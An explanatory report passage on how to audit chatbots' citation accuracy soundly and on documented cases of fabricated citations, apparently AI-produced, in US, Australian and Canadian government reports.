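Here *m* is the number of answers in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike those answers are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if their results are identical. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

Mendoza and colleagues asked each chatbot six retrieval questions about each federal database and repeated each question ten times, which gives 60 answers per chatbot and database. The table shows how many independent answers these 60 are equivalent to for different values of *ρ*, with the margin of error for a score near 50%.

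| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | ±13 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 11 | ±30 points |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 7 | ±36 points |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | ±40 points |

Suppose a chatbot is asked six questions ten times each and gets all 60 answers wrong. If the answers were independent, the tester could be 95% confident that the chatbot's true accuracy was below 5%. If every run of a question gives the same result, the tester has seen only six independent failures, and the true accuracy could be as high as 39%. The ten runs still show whether the chatbot answers those six questions consistently, but they give little information about its accuracy on other questions.

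Clustering also matters when several chatbots answer the same questions. Across all four chatbots in the Just Facts audit, 115 of 132 answers about right-wing falsehoods were correct, compared with 211 of 268 about left-wing ones. Treating all 400 answers as independent gives a *z* score of 2.03, just above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But each question appears four times. If *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and *z* falls to 2.03 ÷ √1.9, or 1.47. Even a *ρ* of 0.03 would bring *z* below 1.96.

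Researchers sometimes publish intervals that don't account for the correlation between statements in the same response. Wu and colleagues report that sources supported 69.4% of the statements made by GPT-4 with web search, with an interval from 68.5% to 70.3%. That is about as narrow as it would be if all 7,408 statements were independent, but they came from 1,193 responses, with about six in each. If *ρ* were 0.5, the interval would run from about 67.4% to 71.4%. The wider interval would not change the study's conclusions, but intervals that wide could make it uncertain which of two chatbots ranks higher when they are only a point or two apart.

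### Why results expire

A company can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so a later reader who sees only "ChatGPT" in a report has almost no idea which model was tested. Even a version number may cover several updates. Some programming interfaces offer dated versions. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used "gpt-4-1106-preview" and gave the date of their requests, January 20, 2024. A dated version makes a test easier to repeat until the company withdraws that version, although ordinary users may be using a different one.

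New models also replace old ones quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than three weeks after Just Facts published its results for ChatGPT 5.5. Those results still describe the system people were using that summer, but a reader choosing a chatbot today needs a test of current models.

A search-augmented model's answers can change even if the model doesn't. Full Fact has asked chatbots about claims just before publishing its own fact checks of them. Some chatbots answered wrongly, then gave the correct answer days later, often citing the new article. A tester who asked only the second time would have recorded a success that depended on Full Fact's work.

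Results can depend as much on how a tester accesses the model as on the model itself. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 both with web browsing and through the programming interface without browsing. With browsing, 99% of the cited addresses worked and the sources supported 69% of statements. Without browsing, 69% of the addresses worked and the sources supported 42% of statements. A result labeled only "GPT-4" could refer to either setup. Free and paid plans may also differ in the model, the search tool and the number of searches, so results for the free chatbots in the federal trial can't be compared directly with those for the paid ones in the Just Facts audit.

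Publishing an audit's questions can make them less reliable for later tests. Many of the Just Facts questions were already online, and the full set is now public, together with the correct answers. A chatbot that does well on them next year may have improved, or it may be using the published answers. But keeping everything secret would prevent outsiders from checking the grading. A tester can avoid both problems by writing matched pairs, such as the same spending question about two similar counties, then publishing one and saving the other for the next round.

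### A protocol for a sound audit

1. **Choose the margin first.** For a score near 50%, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 96 questions, five points takes 384, and three points takes 1,067. Comparing two chatbots reliably takes more. List the planned comparisons in the pre-analysis plan, and correct for their number.

2. **Ask each question at least three times, in new conversations.** This shows how much the answers vary, but new questions do more to narrow the margin. If *ρ* is 0.7, asking 100 questions three times gives a margin of 8.8 points, while asking 300 different questions once gives 5.7.

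3. **Record the conditions.** Note the exact model and version, the date and time, the country, the subscription, whether the test used the app or the programming interface, and whether the model searched the web.

4. **Save every reply and every cited page on the day of the test.** Give all graders the same copies. *Verify with Caution* (2025) points to research that found unequal access to information to be a major source of disagreement between human and automatic graders.

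5. **Use two graders who work blind.** Hide the chatbot's name, the other grader's verdicts and any LLM judge's verdict. A third person then settles the disagreements. Mix in some citations with known verdicts to measure the graders' own accuracy, and keep the sessions short. NORC's *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data* warns that tired experts may leave assessments incomplete, and describes how the research organisation gave its reviewers 25 prepared examples to reduce the work.

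6. **Budget for the grading.** *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) puts the cost of checking a claim from scratch at about $7.50. At that price, 400 claims would cost $3,000, though checking a saved page should be cheaper than searching for evidence. If the budget covers only a sample, an LLM judge can grade the rest, with its error rates estimated from the sample and the results corrected.

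7. **Score the answer, the source's existence and its support separately.** Keep the three scores together for each reply. To calculate the margins, have a program repeatedly draw whole questions at random, with all their runs and citations, and measure how much the scores vary from draw to draw.

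## Fabricated citations in government documents

Governments and the consultants they hire have published documents with the same faults that testers find in chatbots' citations. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are well documented: two from the US government, two from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, and one from Australia. Someone responsible for the document has conceded that AI was used in each of the Canadian and Australian cases, but AI use is only suspected in the US cases.

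### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic illness in children. The administration planned to base policy recommendations on it and had asked Congress for another $500 million for Kennedy's initiative, according to NPR's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025).

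Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days checking the 522 citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They published their findings in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. Seven of the cited works did not appear to exist, and dozens of other entries had broken links, wrong authors or wrong issue numbers.

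The reporters looked up journal issues and wrote to the listed authors. One entry listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on adolescent mental health in *JAMA Pediatrics*, with a volume, issue and DOI. The DOI did not work, the issue contained no such paper, and Keyes said neither she nor her colleagues had written it, although they had studied the subject.

The commission also misattributed claims to real studies. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review compared antidepressants only with one another and with placebo. It cited another study for a claim about how screens affect children's sleep, but the participants were college students.

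The White House blamed formatting for the errors, and a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said that correcting "minor citation and formatting errors" had not changed the report's substance. But formatting can't explain a citation to a nonexistent paper, and some of the substance did change. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, found that the new version replaced the fake citations with real sources and reworded some of the findings. Experts told the fact-checkers that nonexistent titles and mischaracterised papers are hallmarks of AI, but this evidence is circumstantial.

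### Deloitte's welfare review in Australia

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to check a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in it and drew attention to them, Newsday (2025) reports.

*Documents released under FOI*, a collection of emails and letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, shows that Deloitte cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote, and an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist. Deloitte also gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney and used it to justify a principle of software design. According to the complaint, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte's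 summary of a Federal Court case contained a made-up quotation.

Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted three nonexistent academic references in the first version of Deloitte's report, but more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the second. Both counts can be right, because Deloitte cited one of the Crawford works on five pages.

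Deloitte told the government that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without disclosing that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. The department demanded a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid.

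The corrected report may still mislead readers about the role of AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte says it updated the methodology to record the AI use that the department had agreed to for the technical work. The letter mentions no similar note about the citations, where AI probably introduced the errors.

### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

In August 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools, colleges and universities. Its two co-chairs, both education professors, spent 18 months on the plan, which cost C$755,000. In September, the broadcaster CBC reported that the plan cited at least 15 journal articles and documents that don't exist (quoted in Price, 2025, *Newfoundland’s 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don’t Exist*). One citation was for a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly from Canada's National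 Film Board.

Some of the entries came from style guides that print fictitious references as examples, according to DigiconAsia (2025). A model could easily reproduce such an example because it looks like a real reference, and a person in a hurry could copy one too.

Bernard Davis, then the education minister, insisted that AI had played no part. He told reporters it was "preposterous" to think that someone would ask AI for a whole education accord with 450 citations (VOCM, 2025). But these errors can occur without AI generating the whole plan. In Australia, Deloitte's use of AI on the citations was probably enough to cause similar errors.

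After a change of government, the education department referred to "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI", according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The department thus acknowledged that AI was involved, but its wording did not identify who had used it. The co-chairs said they could only assume the errors had arisen within government. The government took the plan off its website and hired an editing firm to check every reference.

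A second case followed within three months. Deloitte had charged C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan for staffing Newfoundland and Labrador's health service. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan contained at least four citations to research that doesn't exist (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*). Deloitte said it had "selectively used" AI to support citations but had not used it to write the plan, according to CBC coverage collected in Ground News' *Opposition, union leaders say fake citations in N.L. health plan*.

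The accounting profession did not penalize Deloitte. The province's professional body for accountants opened an investigation after a resident complained (The Independent, *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*), but in August 2026 it said it could not investigate the firm (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). Brake also reports that internal emails show Deloitte helped write the government's response to the original story.

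*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reviews five episodes in which AI errors embarrassed governments, including one in South Africa in 2026 over a draft policy on AI.

### The ruling on teen pregnancy grants

The second US case reached a federal court. Congress had set aside $101 million for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2026. In June, HHS invited applications for the money in two notices. It required grant recipients to teach abstinence and "body literacy", meaning knowledge of how a healthy body works. It claimed that girls who learn this are "much more likely to remain abstinent". Two counties and two non-profits sued.

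On July 4, a legal assistant working for the plaintiffs tried to find all seven articles that HHS had cited. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers describes the search under oath in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Motion for Stay* (2026). The assistant first searched Google for each author, title and journal, and found only two. For the other five, she opened the index of the cited journal issue or the publisher's website, then looked through the authors' lists of publications.

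| Work as HHS cited it | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Hall and others, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012, pages 1–8 | No such article in the issue, whose print articles begin at page 388, or on Hall's CV |
| Klaus, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | No such work on the institute's website |
| Polis and Zabin, *Contraception*, 2012 | An article with a similar title by the same authors, in another journal |
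| Manhart and others, on adolescents, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | An article with a similar title in another journal, about adults aged 18 to 39 |
| Sinai and others, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | Not in the issue; an article with a similar title in another journal |
| O'Donnell, 2009 | Exists |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, 2017 | Exists |

In a *Memorandum Opinion* issued on August 19, 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that studies cited in HHS notices "appear either not to exist" or not to support the claims attached to them, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The link to AI is an inference from the pattern of errors. The court did not establish how HHS had written the notices, and HHS did not immediately comment on the ruling, according to Education Week (2026).

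Cooper blocked HHS from carrying out the new policy while the case continues, but did not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled. HHS's citations of studies that appear not to exist take up one passage of the 61-page opinion, which also found that HHS had probably used impermissibly vague terms, ignored evidence against abstinence-only teaching and changed its policy without explanation. HealthDay (2026) gave the citations too much weight when it reported that the judge had blocked the changes because of them. The judge might well have ruled the same way if the notices had contained no footnotes.

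### Claims that depended on the fake source

How much a fabricated citation matters depends on what evidence for the claim is left when it is gone.

Without the bad references, the teen pregnancy notices cite almost no evidence. Congress reserves three quarters of the main grant money for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS therefore needed evidence for anything it made compulsory, yet it acknowledged in the same notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Apart from the five bad references, that notice's footnotes contain only a definition of health promotion and a study of how a pelvic health curriculum affected girls' knowledge. Judging by their titles, neither is about abstinence. The plaintiffs add that the real articles HHS may have had in mind don't support its claims either.

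According to CTV News, one of the invented articles in Deloitte's Canadian plan purported to weigh the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province instead of overseas. The plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring, so where to recruit was one of the main questions its readers needed answered.

The "Make America Healthy Again" commission's report cited two studies as "broadly illustrative" of how drug advertising had led to more prescriptions for children, but neither can be found. It also took a national figure on the overprescribing of asthma drugs from an invented paper. Harold Farber, the supposed first author, had done similar research, but only on one managed care programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015. He called the national claim an overgeneralisation. The fake Keyes paper matters less, because she and her colleagues have published real research on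 the subject that the commission could have cited.

Deloitte's Australian report comes closest to a case where the fake citations didn't matter to the findings. It mainly assessed whether a computer system worked, and a nonexistent book on administrative law has little bearing on that. The botched court summary is more serious, because a system that penalises people on welfare has to follow the law.

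In all four of the 2025 cases, officials or consultants said their conclusions still stood. That may be true, but they had an obvious interest in saying it. Deloitte Australia based its assurance on an "independent review" that its own chief risk officer directed. Finding a real source afterwards can show that a claim is true, but not that the writers had evidence when they made it. Someone who looks only for a study that supports a published claim will often find one.

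### Why reviewers missed them

Reviewers mostly judge whether a reference looks plausible, and these fabricated references did. Keyes studies adolescent mental health, Carney published in the issue that Deloitte cited, and Polis and Zabin wrote an article together whose title begins "Missed Conceptions". A specialist who recognises the name may be even less likely than a layperson to look the work up. Often only the supposed author can spot the problem at a glance, and government reviewers don't usually contact the people cited in footnotes.

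Opening a few references is a weak safeguard when most are genuine. The table shows the chance that a reviewer who opens references at random will find at least one that doesn't exist. It uses the numbers reporters found and Davis's figure of 450 citations for the Education Accord.

| Document | Citations | Nonexistent | Chance after opening 5 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | 522 | 7 | 7% | 24% | 78% |
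| Education Accord | 450 | 15 | 16% | 50% | 98% |

That excuse doesn't apply to the teen pregnancy notices. Five of the seven references were bad, so anyone who looked up three of them would have found at least one bad reference.

The errors may also have entered after the experts finished reading. Deloitte Australia described its use of AI on citations as a publishing task. If someone leaves a footnote as "Crawford, rule of law, 2021" and a model later fills in the rest, a reviewer of the earlier draft won't have seen the invented title.

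A complete check is tedious but costs little compared with these contracts. Two reporters wrote the NOTUS investigation, so if they did all the checking, each checked about 50 references a day. At that pace, one person would have needed nine working days to check the Education Accord.

These cases don't show how common the problem is. They were found by people who went looking, including a scholar who knew the field, reporters examining a controversial report, and lawyers who wanted to win a case. The Independent published its findings on the health plan after the Education Accord had already caused a scandal. None of these people drew a random sample of government reports, so there is no equivalent of the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, and the overall rate is unknown. Most of the counts within each document are also minimums.

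### What governments now require

Australia has gone furthest in changing its contracts, and it started before the Deloitte scandal. According to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*, the government published an updated set of model contract clauses on AI in March 2025. The law firm Mallesons explains that one clause requires suppliers to get written approval before using AI to provide a service. Deloitte had signed its contract in December 2024, before the update.

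The finance department has since revised the standard documents that agencies use to hire consultants from two government supplier panels. Under the new templates, described in Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174*, an agency either forbids AI or consents to it. If it consents, the supplier must:

- explain which AI systems it will use, how and to what extent
- use only systems that the agency has approved
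- check the quality of what they produce
- keep detailed records of their use

The government also plans clauses that hold consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, Oberon Review reports. In December 2025, officials told senators that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's position as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

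Newfoundland and Labrador moved more slowly. After the first scandal, the new premier's office said it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. After the second, the government promised "strict review, human verification, and transparent quality controls" for any use of AI and said it would review its policies.

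None of these governments has offered evidence that its rules reduce fabricated citations, and the Australian case gives some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. Deloitte had an internal policy on telling clients about AI, but its staff didn't follow it. The department knew that Deloitte was using AI on the computer code, but this didn't prevent fabricated citations in the footnotes. The new duty to check AI output is also limited, because it helps only if the supplier realises that a citation tidied up by a model counts as AI output.

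Requiring someone to open every reference avoids this difficulty, since it catches a fake whether a model or a person made it up. A department could ask the contractor for a saved copy of each source with the supporting passage marked, then check a random sample itself. No contractor could have supplied copies of Crawford's missing books. The method hasn't had a proper trial in government either, but the legal assistant's search shows how little work it can take.

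Correcting a single document is not enough. HHS issued its teen pregnancy notices 13 months after the "Make America Healthy Again" report, while Kennedy still led the department.
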